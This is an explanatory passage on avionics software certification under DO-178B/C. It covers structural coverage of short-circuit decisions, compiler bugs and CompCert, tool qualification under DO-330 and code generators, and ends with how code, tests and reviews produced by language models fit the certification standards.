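For MC/DC, the proposal relied on how compilers translate some decisions. Ada has short-circuit operators, `and then` and `or else`, which skip the right-hand side when the left-hand side determines the result. With these operators, the gear warning becomes `Warn := (Low and then not Locked) or else Test;`, which a compiler can translate into three conditional branches, one for each condition.

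| Branch | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the aircraft low? | Go to branch 2 | Go to branch 3 |
| 2 | Is the gear not locked? | Warning on | Go to branch 3 |
| 3 | Is the crew pressing the test switch? | Warning on | Warning off |

Object branch coverage means that the tests have taken every such branch both ways. Three tests on the gear warning show that this is not enough to claim MC/DC for short-circuit decisions, although engineers commonly accepted for a long time that it was. The letters stand for the height, the gear and the switch, as before, and a dash marks a condition that the program skips.

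| Test | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Branch 3 | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TT- | Yes | Yes | Skipped | On |
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | On |
| F-F | No | Skipped | No | Off |

The tests take every branch both ways, but MC/DC for three conditions needs at least four tests. The program checks the landing gear in two of the tests, and the warning comes on in both, so they don't show that the state of the gear affects the warning.

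Suppose the programmer had left out `not` and written `(Low and then Locked) or else Test`. The warning would sound on every normal landing and stay silent with the gear up. If the tester happened to press the switch in the first test, all three tests would still pass and take all three branches both ways. Measured coverage would be complete even though the program does the opposite of what HLR-7 requires. MC/DC would expose the mistake because it requires two tests with the aircraft low and the switch off, one with the gear locked and one with it not locked, and the program would fail both.

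Chilenski and Kurtz analysed a decision of the same form in 2007 and found that only two sets of three tests cover all its branches. For the gear warning, one is the set above. The other, TT-, TFF and F-T, does not prove the effect of the height. Semi-official discussion material supporting DO-178B had wrongly suggested that object branch coverage of short-circuit decisions could achieve MC/DC.

CAST addressed the general question in its 2003 paper CAST-17, on structural coverage of object code. The regulators allowed an applicant to measure coverage on object code if it supplied an analysis showing that the result was equivalent to coverage measured on source code. The three tests above are a counterexample to any such analysis that relies on branches alone.

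### When branch coverage is enough

Comar, Guitton and colleagues (2012), in *Formalization and Comparison of MCDC and Object Branch Coverage Criteria*, worked out exactly when the two criteria agree for short-circuit decisions. They used the Alloy tool to search small decisions for counterexamples, then proved the result for decisions of any size.

A diagram of the checks in a decision shows whether covering every branch in the object code guarantees MC/DC. If only one route leads to each check, any set of tests that takes every branch both ways also achieves MC/DC. If more than one route leads to some check, and the decision's conditions can vary independently, a set of tests can take every branch both ways without achieving MC/DC.

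In the gear warning, two routes lead to the test switch, one when the aircraft is high and one when it is low with the gear locked. Moving the switch to the front, as in `Test or else (Low and then not Locked)`, leaves a single route to each check. The logic is unchanged, but taking every branch both ways now requires at least four tests, and any set of tests that does this achieves MC/DC. A programmer can apply the rule without drawing a diagram. Once each `not` applies to a single condition, the left-hand side of an `and then` must not contain an `or else`, and the left-hand side of an `or else` must not contain an `and then`.

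MC/DC can require several more tests than branch coverage of the object code. Comar and colleagues described a family of decisions in which three tests take every branch both ways, however many conditions there are. With 11 conditions, even the more lenient masking form of MC/DC needs at least seven tests.

Such decisions are rare in practice. In two industrial applications, fewer than 1% of decisions had a check with more than one route to it. In AdaCore's own coverage tool, the figure was 4 out of 1,026. To establish MC/DC for these decisions, the tool has to record the order in which the program took its branches, whereas for the others it only has to record whether each branch went both ways. Recording the order for every decision in the tool's test suite produced 5.06 gigabytes of data. Recording it only where necessary produced 1.37 gigabytes, barely more than the 1.33 gigabytes for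 branch coverage alone. An applicant can therefore gather the evidence from object code with little more data than branch coverage requires, provided that its tool treats the exceptions correctly.

Even complete coverage of the object code would not show that code added by the compiler is correct. Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* points out that tests could cover all the code even if every one of them failed. Checking the `rem` operator, for example, requires running the branch for a divisor of −1 and knowing that the answer should be zero. AdaCore therefore wrote requirements for the added instructions before testing them.

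### How often compilers go wrong

Researchers have found many compiler bugs. In 2008, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah reported that all 13 production-quality C compilers they tested sometimes produced incorrect code for "volatile" variables. Programmers use these variables for values that can change outside the program's control, such as the reading from a landing gear sensor that the program takes directly from the hardware.

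Regehr and Eide then worked with Xuejun Yang and Yang Chen on Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if it gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. By 2011, after three years, the team had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

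Later campaigns generated tests in other ways and kept finding bugs. Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su took existing programs and deleted parts that did not run on a given input, which should not change the result for that input. In 2014 they reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler system, after 11 months of testing. YARPGen, a random program generator that Regehr developed with Vsevolod Livinskii and Dmitry Babokin, had found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's C++ compiler by 2020. In 2023, Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues used language models to write the test programs and found 98 bugs in GCC, Clang (the C compiler built on LLVM) and several other systems.

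These totals do not give an error rate for avionics. The campaigns used unusual programs, often with strong optimisation, while avionics companies write plain code, optimise little, and stay with one compiler version whose known bugs they can look up. But the campaigns cast doubt on how many compiler errors the CAST-12 method can catch. Many of the bugs appeared only when several features combined in a particular way, and AdaCore examined its features mostly one at a time. The method is good at finding code that the compiler adds routinely, such as the branch for −1. The requirements-based tests, which run on the object code of the actual product, are more likely to reveal a rare mistranslation.

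### Checking the whole program automatically

Another option is to compare all of a product's object code with its source, which removes the need to assume that samples are representative. Doing this by hand would take far too long for a large program. Brauer and colleagues automated the comparison for their Airbus work in a tool called RTT-STO. According to the *RTT-STO Product Whitepaper* from Verified Systems International, which sells the tool, RTT-STO analyses C code and the corresponding assembly code, a readable form of the machine instructions, without running either.

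The tool represents each version of the program as a graph, in which every stretch of code without a jump is a point and every possible jump is an arrow between points. It then tries to prove that the two graphs have the same shape. If they do, the compiler has neither added nor removed branches. The gear warning's three branches would match the three conditions in its source, but the four extra branches for `mod` would match nothing, and an engineer would have to explain them. Further analyses examine where the program keeps its data and what it writes to memory, so they can also find side effects within a stretch of code without jumps.

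Matching shapes do not prove that the two versions calculate the same values. If the compiler used "at most 800" where the source has "less than 800", the graphs would be identical, and engineers would need a test at exactly 800 feet to find the difference. But the comparison does apply to the code that will fly, and engineers can repeat it after every change without redoing the manual work.

### A compiler with a proof

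CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof of its correctness. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, the French computer science institute, wrote it largely in Coq, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and Leroy's team proved that each translation preserves the program's behaviour. Together, these proofs show that if CompCert produces assembly code from a C program whose behaviour the language defines, the assembly code behaves as the C program does.

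Csmith provided an independent check on this claim. The Utah team found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover at the time. In one case, CompCert's model of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert produced an instruction that the assembler rejected. In the verified middle part of the compiler, the team used about six years of processor time and found none of the wrong-code errors it had found in every other compiler it tested.

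The proof has several limits that matter to an applicant:

- It ends at assembly code, so the assembler and linker that turn this into executable object code still need other evidence.
- It does not apply to source code with undefined behaviour, such as reading the sixth element of a five-element array.
- It depends on the formal descriptions of the C language and the processor being accurate.
- It does not show that the program finishes on time.

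Companies that prove properties of source code, as Airbus did with Caveat on the A380, can use CompCert to carry those properties down to the assembly code. CompCert could also change how companies deal with optimisation. Airbus traditionally compiled flight control software without optimisation so that engineers could trace each source pattern to a predictable pattern of instructions. Airbus engineers and academic partners tried CompCert on a program similar in size and function to real flight control software, running on a similar computer. CompCert's optimised code had shorter worst-case running times than the unoptimised code.

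In one published certification case from the nuclear industry, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used CompCert for software that controls emergency generators at nuclear power plants. It used the proof as part of its evidence about the compiler under IEC 60880, the industry's standard for its most critical software. Under DO-178C, an applicant using a verified compiler would still have to run tests on the target computer. A Level A applicant would also have to identify any code that CompCert or the linker added and show that it was correct, although the proof could form part of that argument for the code that CompCert produced.

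## Qualifying tools, including code generators

A compiler needs no qualification because the project's tests run on the code it produces. Many other tools get no such check. Suppose the gear warning team uses a program to measure MC/DC, and it reports full coverage although one test is missing. Nobody will find the gap, because the team uses the program instead of working out the coverage by hand. Tool qualification is the process of showing that an applicant can rely on a tool whose output nobody checks.

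### When a tool needs qualification

The rule that exempts compilers is in section 12.2 of both editions and covers every tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a process in the standard. If nobody verifies the tool's output, the applicant has to show that the tool gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, quotes three questions that the FAA gave its staff for applying the rule in DO-178B. In short:

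- Could the tool insert an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one?
- Will the tool's output go without the verification that the standard describes?
- Will the project use the output to meet or replace an objective?

The tool needs qualification only if the answer to all three is yes.

| Tool on the gear warning project | Who checks its output | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Text editor | Reviewers read the source code | Not needed |
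| Compiler | Testers run the object code | Not needed |
| Coverage tool | Nobody | Needed |
| Program that compares test results with expected results | Nobody | Needed |
| Program that writes the 800-foot threshold into a configuration file | Nobody | Needed |

If an engineer compares a configuration file with the requirement, the program that wrote the file does not need to be qualified. The applicant has to qualify only the tool functions it relies on, provided that the tool's other functions cannot interfere with them.

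The need to qualify emulators, which imitate the aircraft's computer on an ordinary workstation, is less clear-cut. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, reports the committee's answer for DO-178C. A team has to qualify an emulator only if it wants tests on the emulator to count towards the objective that the object code is compatible with the target computer. The team can qualify it by running a representative set of tests on both the emulator and the target computer and comparing the results.

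### Development tools and verification tools

DO-178B distinguishes development tools, which can introduce errors because their output becomes part of the airborne software, from verification tools, which cannot introduce errors but may fail to detect them. In the table, the program that writes the configuration file is a development tool, and the coverage tool and the comparison program are verification tools.

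Verification tools are much easier to qualify. The applicant writes Tool Operational Requirements, which describe what the tool does and the environment it runs in, and shows that the tool complies with them in normal operating conditions. The applicant also puts the tool under configuration management and quality assurance. For the coverage tool, an engineer could write short programs, work out by hand what a set of tests covers, and check whether the tool's results match. The engineer does not need the tool's source code or any records from its maker.

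A development tool must satisfy the same objectives as the airborne software it produces, normally at the same software level. A generator that writes Level A code therefore needs its own plans, requirements, independent reviews and tests, with MC/DC of the generator's code. An applicant can argue for a lower level based on how much credit it claims for the tool and how likely the project's other checks are to catch the tool's errors.

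The applicant must also show that a development tool complies with its operational requirements in abnormal conditions, such as a full disk or an operating system failure. CAST, the regulators' team, discussed such failures in a 2002 paper on code generators, which Kornecki quotes. CAST was mainly concerned about source code that does not comply with the generator's requirements but still compiles and runs. For example, if the gear warning's generator crashes halfway and leaves a file that compiles without the test switch, the fault could reach the aircraft, whereas a crash that leaves no file would only delay the work.

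Development tools need more rigorous qualification than verification tools because their mistakes have different effects. A development tool can introduce a fault into the software, whereas a verification tool does harm only if the software already has a fault and both the tool and the project's other checks miss it.

### One system at a time

Under DO-178B, an applicant qualifies a tool for a specific system and declares the intention to use it in that system's PSAC. Using the tool on another system may require further qualification. The authority never approves a tool separately from a system, and Kornecki found no central record of qualified tools. Some vendors call their tools "qualifiable", which usually means that the vendor can supply evidence for an applicant to use in its own project.

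One reason for this restriction is that a tool can be adequate for one project and inadequate for another. Suppose a team qualifies a program that checks source code against the company's code standard. Another team's standard limits the number of conditions in a decision, which the program does not check. The evidence from the first project is still true, but it does not cover that rule.

The restriction remains in DO-178C and DO-330, although DO-330 has clearer guidance on reusing evidence. According to Pothon, an applicant can reuse an earlier qualification if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the new project does not require more rigour. If only the workstation changes, the tool's user can assess the effect without the developer's help. If the tool changes, someone has to determine which checks to repeat.

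### What "deterministic" means

Under Section 12.2 of DO-178B, "Only deterministic tools may be qualified." A deterministic tool gives the same output for the same input in the same environment. Without this property, testing a tool would reveal little about how it would behave later. For example, an engineer could check every line of code that a generator produced from a diagram, then get different code from the same diagram the next day.

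A deterministic tool can still be incorrect, as when a code generator puts brackets in the same wrong place every time. The definition of determinism also does not cover how the tool works internally or how long it takes to run.

The FAA thought people were reading the sentence too strictly. In its order on software approval, it accepted a tool whose output varies if the applicant can show that every possible variation is correct. Its example was a drawing tool that stores diagrams in internal tables. The sequence of the table entries affects the output and the user cannot control it, but the applicant can still establish that the output is correct. The strict reading still applies to tools that affect the final executable program in the aircraft.

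That exception seems to apply to code generators. A generator might declare the variables `Low` and `Warn` in a different order from one run to the next. Both versions of the source code would be correct, but the compiler might put the variables at different addresses, so the executable object code would differ.

Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, found much confusion about how to show determinism. One vendor said it had tested determinism implicitly, through more than 6,000 models built with its tool. Another repeated the same tests and checked that the results stayed the same. Repeating tests can reveal that a tool's output varies, but cannot prove that it never will, especially on a networked workstation running many other programs. Kornecki and colleagues doubted that anyone could realistically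 test the requirement and suggested "predictability", which they thought easier to measure. They also compared determinism to a one-to-one mathematical function, which is stricter than DO-178B's definition. DO-178B allows two different diagrams to produce the same code, as long as each always produces that code.

Neither the FAA's list of changes between DO-178B and DO-178C nor Pothon's account of DO-330 mentions the sentence on determinism. The reason for that sentence still applies to any tool that an applicant qualifies by testing, and it is an obstacle to qualifying language models, which can give different answers to the same request.

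### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C replaced the terms "development tool" and "verification tool" with three criteria. The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Criterion 1: the output is part of the airborne software | Criterion 2: the tool automates verification, and its result also justifies dropping other work | Criterion 3: the tool could only fail to detect an error, and criterion 2 does not apply |
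|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 1 covers the old development tools. The committee split the old verification tools between criteria 2 and 3, according to how much credit the applicant claims.

An analysis program might examine the gear warning's source code and prove that no array index can go out of range. If the team uses this result only to replace a reviewer's check for that mistake, the program falls under criterion 3. If the team also uses it to justify dropping its tests with out-of-range indexes, the same program falls under criterion 2.

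Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several filters, so that a test may catch an error that a review missed. A project that drops the tests depends more heavily on the analysis program. DO-178B did not treat this use of a tool separately, so a team could claim credit for the dropped tests with the same evidence required of any verification tool. The committee raised the requirement for Levels A and B only.

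The change matters most to companies that buy their tools. TQL-5 requires no data from the tool's developer, so the user can do all the qualification work. TQL-4 requires a description of every function in the tool, information on its architecture, and checks that the tool complies with its requirements. A vendor may not have these records or may not want to share them. The applicant can then produce the missing records itself, or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and still run the tests. If it records its use of the tool at TQL-5 for some time and the tests never find an error that the tool missed, it can offer that history as part of the case for TQL-4.

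### What DO-330 added

The committee published its new guidance on tools as a separate document, DO-330, rather than as a supplement like those for models and formal methods. It did so because it wanted other industries to use the guidance, and because a wider market might encourage vendors to make more and better tools. Each industry has to define its own criteria for choosing a tool's qualification level, and DO-330 applies once the level is chosen. A joint committee is now revising the document.

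DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user and its developer. The user decides what the project needs from the tool, installs it and checks that it meets those needs. The developer writes the tool's detailed requirements, design and code, and verifies them. For commercial tools, the developer can write general operational requirements in advance, and each user adds the needs and limits of its own project.

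One new step is validation, which software teams leave to the system engineers. No system engineers do this for a tool, so its user has to check that the operational requirements are complete enough for the credit claimed. For example, if the requirements for a coverage tool never mention decisions with more than ten conditions, the tool could meet every requirement and still be unsuitable for a project that has such decisions. At every level, the applicant also has to analyse the tool's known problems, which can be difficult if the vendor does not publish them.

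DO-330 also accounts for tools running on ordinary computers. DO-178B's rule for development tools had led people to ask whether a Level A tool needed its own object code verification. According to Pothon, DO-330 does not require this and instead covers "external components", such as the operating system's routines for handling files and memory. The developer must identify these components at the more demanding levels, and at TQL-1 the tests must exercise the ones the tool uses.

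### Three ways to use a code generator

Suppose the gear warning's designers specify the logic in a control diagram rather than in words. One block compares the height with 800. An AND block combines the result with the inverted gear-locked signal, and an OR block adds the test switch. The diagram contains the low-level requirements, and a code generator turns it into source code.

A diagram has no brackets, so the generator has to place them in the code. A programmer who misplaces a bracket gets one line wrong, whereas a generator with a faulty rule for brackets repeats the mistake wherever the same pattern of blocks occurs, possibly in hundreds of places. There are three ways to deal with this risk.

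If a team verifies generated code as if a person had written it, the generator needs no qualification, and the team can change to a new version whenever it likes. But this saves only the time spent writing code. Reviewers still have to compare every generated line with the diagram, and testers have to run the same tests as for handwritten code. Generated code can also be long and hard to read. In one experiment by Kornecki and colleagues, students used six commercial tools to build a simulated microwave oven from the same ten requirements, and the programs ranged from 160 to 11,200 lines.

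Qualifying a code generator for Level A software means meeting the Level A software objectives under DO-178B, or the TQL-1 objectives under DO-178C. The developer has to state the translation rule for every kind of block and show that the generator follows it. The applicant can then claim credit for the six objectives on reviewing source code, including compliance with the low-level requirements, conformity to the code standard and traceability. Part of the review remains, because someone still has to check that the generator processed every diagram, and the longest running time and memory use can't be determined until the code exists.

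The applicant may also be able to save some testing against the low-level requirements. Pothon describes three scenarios from an appendix to DO-330. The team can keep testing against the diagram for each version of the software. It can rely on tests written from the requirements above the diagram, such as HLR-7, if they cover the diagram's contents. Or it can run the tests once, while qualifying the generator, on sample diagrams that represent everything the project may draw. The third scenario saves the most testing, but it has the same weakness as the sampling method for compilers, because it assumes that the generator will process a block in a real diagram as it did in the sample. Pothon does not list structural coverage among the objectives that these scenarios can satisfy.

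**A project can qualify a checker instead of the generator.** The checker is a separate program that compares the generated code with the diagram and reports any difference. The generator then needs no qualification, because the checker verifies its output. The checker cannot put an error into the software, so it can qualify as a verification tool under DO-178B or at TQL-5 under DO-178C. It replaces only the reviews that it can fully perform. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) shows why the checker's operational requirements may be harder to write than the generator's. A generator's requirement might be "for an AND block, write this code". The checker needs a requirement to report an error if the code for that block is anything else. It also needs requirements for detecting extra code, departures from the code standard, and differences from the planned architecture. Testing against the low-level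 requirements is unchanged.

| | Verify the output by hand | Qualify the generator | Qualify a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool qualification for Level A under DO-178C | None | TQL-1 for the generator | TQL-5 for the checker |
| Source code reviews | All remain | Nearly all saved | Saved where the checker covers the whole objective |
| Tests against the low-level requirements | All remain | May be cut, or done once during qualification | All remain |
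| Review of the diagram | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Tests against the high-level requirements | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Checks on the compiler's output | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The diagram still needs review because a generator translates whatever the designers draw. If they connect the test switch to the AND block by mistake, a qualified generator will reproduce that mistake in the code.

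All three ways end with source code, which still has to be compiled. The team therefore still has to test the executable object code, and at Level A it has to verify any object code that does not trace to the source. If the team moves its low-level tests into the generator's qualification, it should compile the sample diagrams with the project's own compiler and settings, since the objectives for those tests concern the executable object code. Simple generated code can make the object code easier to verify, because engineers have fewer language features to compare with it. Developers told Kornecki and colleagues that their qualified generators wrote plain sequences of calls to a small, fully tested, handwritten library.

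According to Pothon, applicants have successfully used checkers on generated configuration files or databases, because the checker's developers can specify the correct output exactly. Teams generally need several tools and some manual review to check source code generated from functional diagrams.

### Whether two tools can replace one qualified tool

Few commercial tools come with the records that qualification requires, so applicants often ask whether they can use two unqualified tools and compare the results. Guidance on aircraft systems can similarly allow two independent Level B items to protect against a catastrophic failure, where a single item would have to be Level A. DO-330 lists dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method of qualification but does not specify what credit applicants get for using them.

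The Forum for Aeronautical Software considered publishing a paper on the question, but its members disagreed and withdrew the proposal, so Pothon's paper is his own view. He argues against comparing tools with aircraft systems, because both items in an aircraft system fly and either may contribute to a failure, whereas tools stay on the ground. Most tool errors do no harm, because the tool crashes, the output does not compile, or the mistake is only in a comment. An error is dangerous if it changes what the software does and no later step detects it. He therefore asks which errors could still get through each pair of tools.

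Suppose the gear warning team has two generators that each turn the diagram into source code. A comparison program checks one version against the other, and the team installs only one. In this setup, which is another form of the checker, the second generator and the comparison program together verify the first generator's output and need qualification at TQL-5 as a single tool. A match does not by itself show that the code follows the code standard or the architecture, so the team still has to cover those objectives.

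For an analysis program under criterion 2 at Levels A and B, Pothon suggests that an applicant could save work by qualifying two dissimilar programs at TQL-5 instead of one at TQL-4, which avoids the need for the vendor's development records. He notes that few commercial tools fall into this category.

Pothon sees no saving from using two tools under criterion 3, because unqualified tools earn no credit however many are used, and one of the two would still need TQL-5. He accepts, though, that two programs may find more errors than one. He also reports that authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified programs for simple work such as comparing files of test results. Qualifying a file comparison program that millions of people use would probably reveal nothing new about it.

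In each of these cases, the applicant has to show that the tools will not make the same mistake. Pothon recommends separate development teams and, where necessary, different technical approaches. The tools should not share libraries, and even two programs written in the same scripting language may be unacceptable, because both depend on the same interpreter. Nobody can measure how independent two tools are, and the same is true of two versions of the flight software. Pothon concludes that dissimilar tools generally bring very little benefit.

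### Why applicants qualified so few development tools

Between 2002 and 2005, researchers led by Andrew Kornecki at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University studied development tools under an FAA contract. They surveyed the industry, held a forum with about 150 participants, and had students build small programs with commercial tools that generate code from diagrams. They published a research report and the handbook for certification staff.

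The surveys drew little response. A questionnaire at an FAA conference in 2002 produced 28 replies, and a longer one sent to more than 700 people brought in 14 more. In November 2004 the researchers sent 570 emails asking about qualified tools and received 11 useful answers. The researchers suggested that most developers had never considered qualifying a development tool, that the rules put them off, or that companies were keeping a competitive advantage secret. The replies don't show which explanation is right.

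From those answers, the researchers identified six development tools that applicants had qualified, most of them in-house products. The table lists five of the six. The details come from informal messages, and the researchers saw no certification records.

| Tool | Reported use |
|---|---|
| SCADE's qualified code generator | Autopilot of the Eurocopter EC155/135 (1999) and the Airbus A340-600 (2001), both at Level A |
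| VAPS's qualified code generator | New avionics for the Super Puma helicopter at Level A (2001) |
| GALA, Airbus's in-house generator | Autopilot and fly-by-wire software |
| GPU, an in-house tool | Engine control for the Pratt & Whitney PW6000 at Level A, with only the parts in use qualified |
| UTBT, which builds configuration tables | Computers on the Boeing 777 and several other aircraft |

SCADE, then a product of Esterel Technologies, is a design tool in which control engineers draw a system as blocks and signals. Its generator appears in the table as QCG, and the later version is called KCG. When the researchers did their survey, a project was using KCG for the Level A brake control software of the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet. The company had bought it as a "qualifiable" tool and expected certification in 2007.

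SCADE is a synchronous language, a kind that suits code generation well. All the blocks in a diagram compute one step together, on a common clock, so the diagram has a single meaning, and the generator has to find an order of instructions that preserves it. In many other languages, two concurrent activities may finish in either order, with different results. This gives a tool more ways to produce code that compiles but does something the designer did not intend.

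The experiments were small. In the first, five students each used a different tool to write a program that collected and averaged data from a flight simulator, and four finished. They had expected design and coding to take 72 hours on average, but it took less than 39. Learning the tools and preparing the project took 78 hours instead of the planned 58, so the two stages together took about 10% less time than planned. This is weak evidence of a saving because the comparison was with the students' own estimates, not with a group writing code by hand. In the second experiment, 14 students rated the tools about 2.3 out of 5 on average, with many complaints about the manuals.

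The researchers also traced most of the generated code back to the requirements, but some tools added code that no requirement called for, such as routines for starting parallel tasks. In some tools, regenerating the code could overwrite changes a programmer had made by hand. Both problems are more serious in avionics than in ordinary software, because DO-178B requires all code to trace to a requirement.

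Kornecki and colleagues list several reasons for the shortage of qualified tools. A project can always verify the generated code instead, which looks cheaper to a manager with one aircraft to certify. The applicant needs the tool's requirements, design and source code, which vendors treat as trade secrets. Commercial tools are also large packages with many functions, few of them designed with DO-178B in mind. New versions appear every six to eight months, far more often than new aircraft, and a new version can require a new qualification. The applicants who succeeded mostly had simple in-house tools with complete records.

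### The argument over cost

Industry's main complaint was that DO-178B applied airborne software requirements to tools that run on desktop computers. A code generator has no real-time deadlines and can crash without hurting anyone, yet a generator for Level A code had to satisfy the Level A objectives. Participants in the 2004 forum called the criteria too stringent and too expensive. The commonly cited figure comes from an internal Honeywell study, which put the cost of qualifying a development tool at 20 or more times that of qualifying a verification tool. Kornecki and colleagues took the figure from a presentation slide and could not obtain their own cost data.

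Rigorous qualification of a Level A code generator is reasonable because the applicant is asking the authority to accept code that nobody has reviewed. The evidence about the generator replaces evidence about every line it will generate, so it needs to be about as strong. The complaint about rigour is better founded for objectives that make no sense on a workstation, such as compatibility with the aircraft's computer, but DO-330 has removed or adapted many of those. It still requires a great deal of work at TQL-1, which Pothon describes as similar to the effort for the airborne software itself.

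Verifying a code generator's output by hand can cost less than qualifying the generator, but it does not reduce the required testing, and the team has to repeat much of the work whenever it generates the code again. Suppose qualifying a generator takes 10,000 hours and saves 1,000 hours of reviews and tests on each release. The company breaks even after ten releases. An engine maker that reuses one generator across a family of engines could reach that number, while a company with a single product and three releases would lose 7,000 hours. If a new version of the generator came out before the tenth release, breaking even would take more releases.

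These figures are invented, but they show why the rule of qualifying a tool for one system at a time matters so much financially. Kornecki and colleagues heard that methods in the industry typically last no longer than two aircraft programmes, or 10 to 14 years, which leaves little time to recover the cost. They recommended finding a way to qualify a tool independently of any project and suggested that a separate laboratory could assess commercial tools. The 2011 committee did not go that far. A vendor can now prepare most of the evidence once and sell it to many applicants, but each applicant must still show its own authority that the tool suits its system.

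## Code written by language models, and components that learn

A language model that wrote source code for an aircraft would need qualification like any other code generator if nobody checked its output. At Level A, that means TQL-1 under DO-178C. It is hard to see how a vendor could supply the evidence, because TQL-1 calls for requirements and a design that explain what the tool does, and a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. Developers could still use such a model under DO-178, because people can check what it writes. A trained network that runs on the aircraft is a harder problem, because those numbers become part of the product.

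### Generated code that people verify

Suppose the programmer of the gear warning gives LLR-7.2 to a language model and gets back a line of Ada. If a second person compares the line with the requirement, a tester runs tests written from the requirements on the object code, and the team measures MC/DC, the project has verified the line as the standard describes for Level A. The model then needs no qualification under section 12.2 of either edition, just as a compiler needs none.

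EASA reasons in the same way about AI tools in general. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification", but that an organisation relying on a tool's output without such checks should qualify the tool to a level that fits the risk. The paper describes an approach for approved organisations of every kind and doesn't mention DO-178C. According to Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA also has a separate line of work on "trustworthy AI tools".

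As with any unqualified generator, a team that uses a language model saves only the time spent writing the code. Reviewing that code may be harder than reviewing a conventional generator's output, because a language model can place the brackets correctly in forty routines and wrongly in the forty-first. A conventional generator repeats its mistakes, so finding one leads reviewers to the rest.

Structural coverage analysis is unusually useful for code written by language models. If a model adds a branch that treats a negative height as zero, and no requirement mentions this behavior, tests written from the requirements never reach the branch, so the coverage report shows a gap.

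Level D is less well protected because almost all the objectives for checking source code, and all those for structural coverage, apply only at Level C and above. An applicant could therefore fly generated Level D code that nobody has read, as long as it passes tests against the high-level requirements. The same objectives apply to handwritten code, but its programmer has at least read it.

### When the model takes on other jobs

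| The model's job | What people still verify | Qualification under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code | The code, by review and by their own tests | None |
| Writes the code and the tests | The code, the test cases and the results | None |
| Writes the low-level requirements and the code | Both, starting from the high-level requirements | None |
| Reviews the code in place of a person | The tests, but not the review | TQL-5, or TQL-4 at Levels A and B if the review also justifies dropping other work |

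DO-178C's reason for limiting how programmers test their own code also applies to models. A model that has version 1 of the gear warning in its prompt can easily write a TC-9 whose expected result is silence. Starting a new session with only the requirement keeps the code from influencing the test, but the same model may still interpret an ambiguous phrase the way it did when writing the code.

Using another company's model helps less than one might expect. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors among more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers. Dissimilar versions of flight software have long had the same problem, and these measurements suggest it is worse for language models.

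Neither edition discusses whether a second model can count as the independent checker. RTCA lets a tool replace a second person in verification, so an applicant might argue that a model can do so too. But if a tool replaces the reviewer, nobody checks its output, which brings back the need to qualify it. The straightforward solution is for a person to work out the expected result of each generated test from the requirement.

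The danger in using a language model to write low-level requirements is that it may add a plausible one that the high-level requirements don't call for. A model asked to expand HLR-7 may well produce LLR-7.3, the rule about keeping the last valid height, because documents of this kind usually cover missing data. The code would comply with LLR-7.3, the tests would pass and the coverage would be complete. The safety assessors would have a chance to object only if a reviewer noticed that nothing in HLR-7 calls for it.

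The risk is greater if the model writes the requirements from existing code. *AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an example in C, a short function that adds two numbers from memory and stores the sum wherever the caller chooses. An earlier tool built on a language model wrote a formal specification for it, and a proof tool confirmed that the code fully satisfied the specification. But if the numbers are 3 and 5 and the caller stores the sum where the 5 is, the function first copies the 3 there, overwriting the 5, and then adds 3 and 3 to get 6. The specification had left out the condition that the destination must not overlap the memory holding the second number.

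Zhou and colleagues' own method analyses the structure of the program before the model writes anything, and it got this part of the specification right for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems. That is a large improvement, but the specification still comes from the code, so the danger of reverse engineering remains.

A model that reviews code in place of a person falls under criterion 3, which leads only to TQL-5, the least demanding tool qualification level. A coverage tool can easily qualify at that level, but a reviewing model would need to meet a requirement something like "report every place where the code departs from its low-level requirement", and a small set of examples cannot show that it does.

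An applicant could instead estimate the model's miss rate by planting errors in code and counting how many it misses. If the model catches all n errors, and the errors are independent of one another and resemble those on the real project, the applicant can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand would take 3,000 planted errors and no misses, which is a lot of work but far less than the billions of hours in the 1993 papers. Human reviewers are not asked for a measured miss rate, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept one for a model under TQL-5.

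If a person reviews the code as well, the model's review is an extra check and needs no qualification. This is probably the safest use of all, but a reviewer who starts from a clean report may read the code less carefully. Tan cites research on automation showing that experts as well as novices grow complacent when a machine has already checked something, and that training alone doesn't prevent it.

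### What a frozen model would settle

A company can run a fixed version of a model on its own computers and set it to give the same text for the same prompt. With enough care over the hardware, this setup meets DO-178B's definition of a deterministic tool. Determinism lets engineers reproduce faults and repeat tests. The 3/n calculation also requires it, and applies only to the exact configuration tested.

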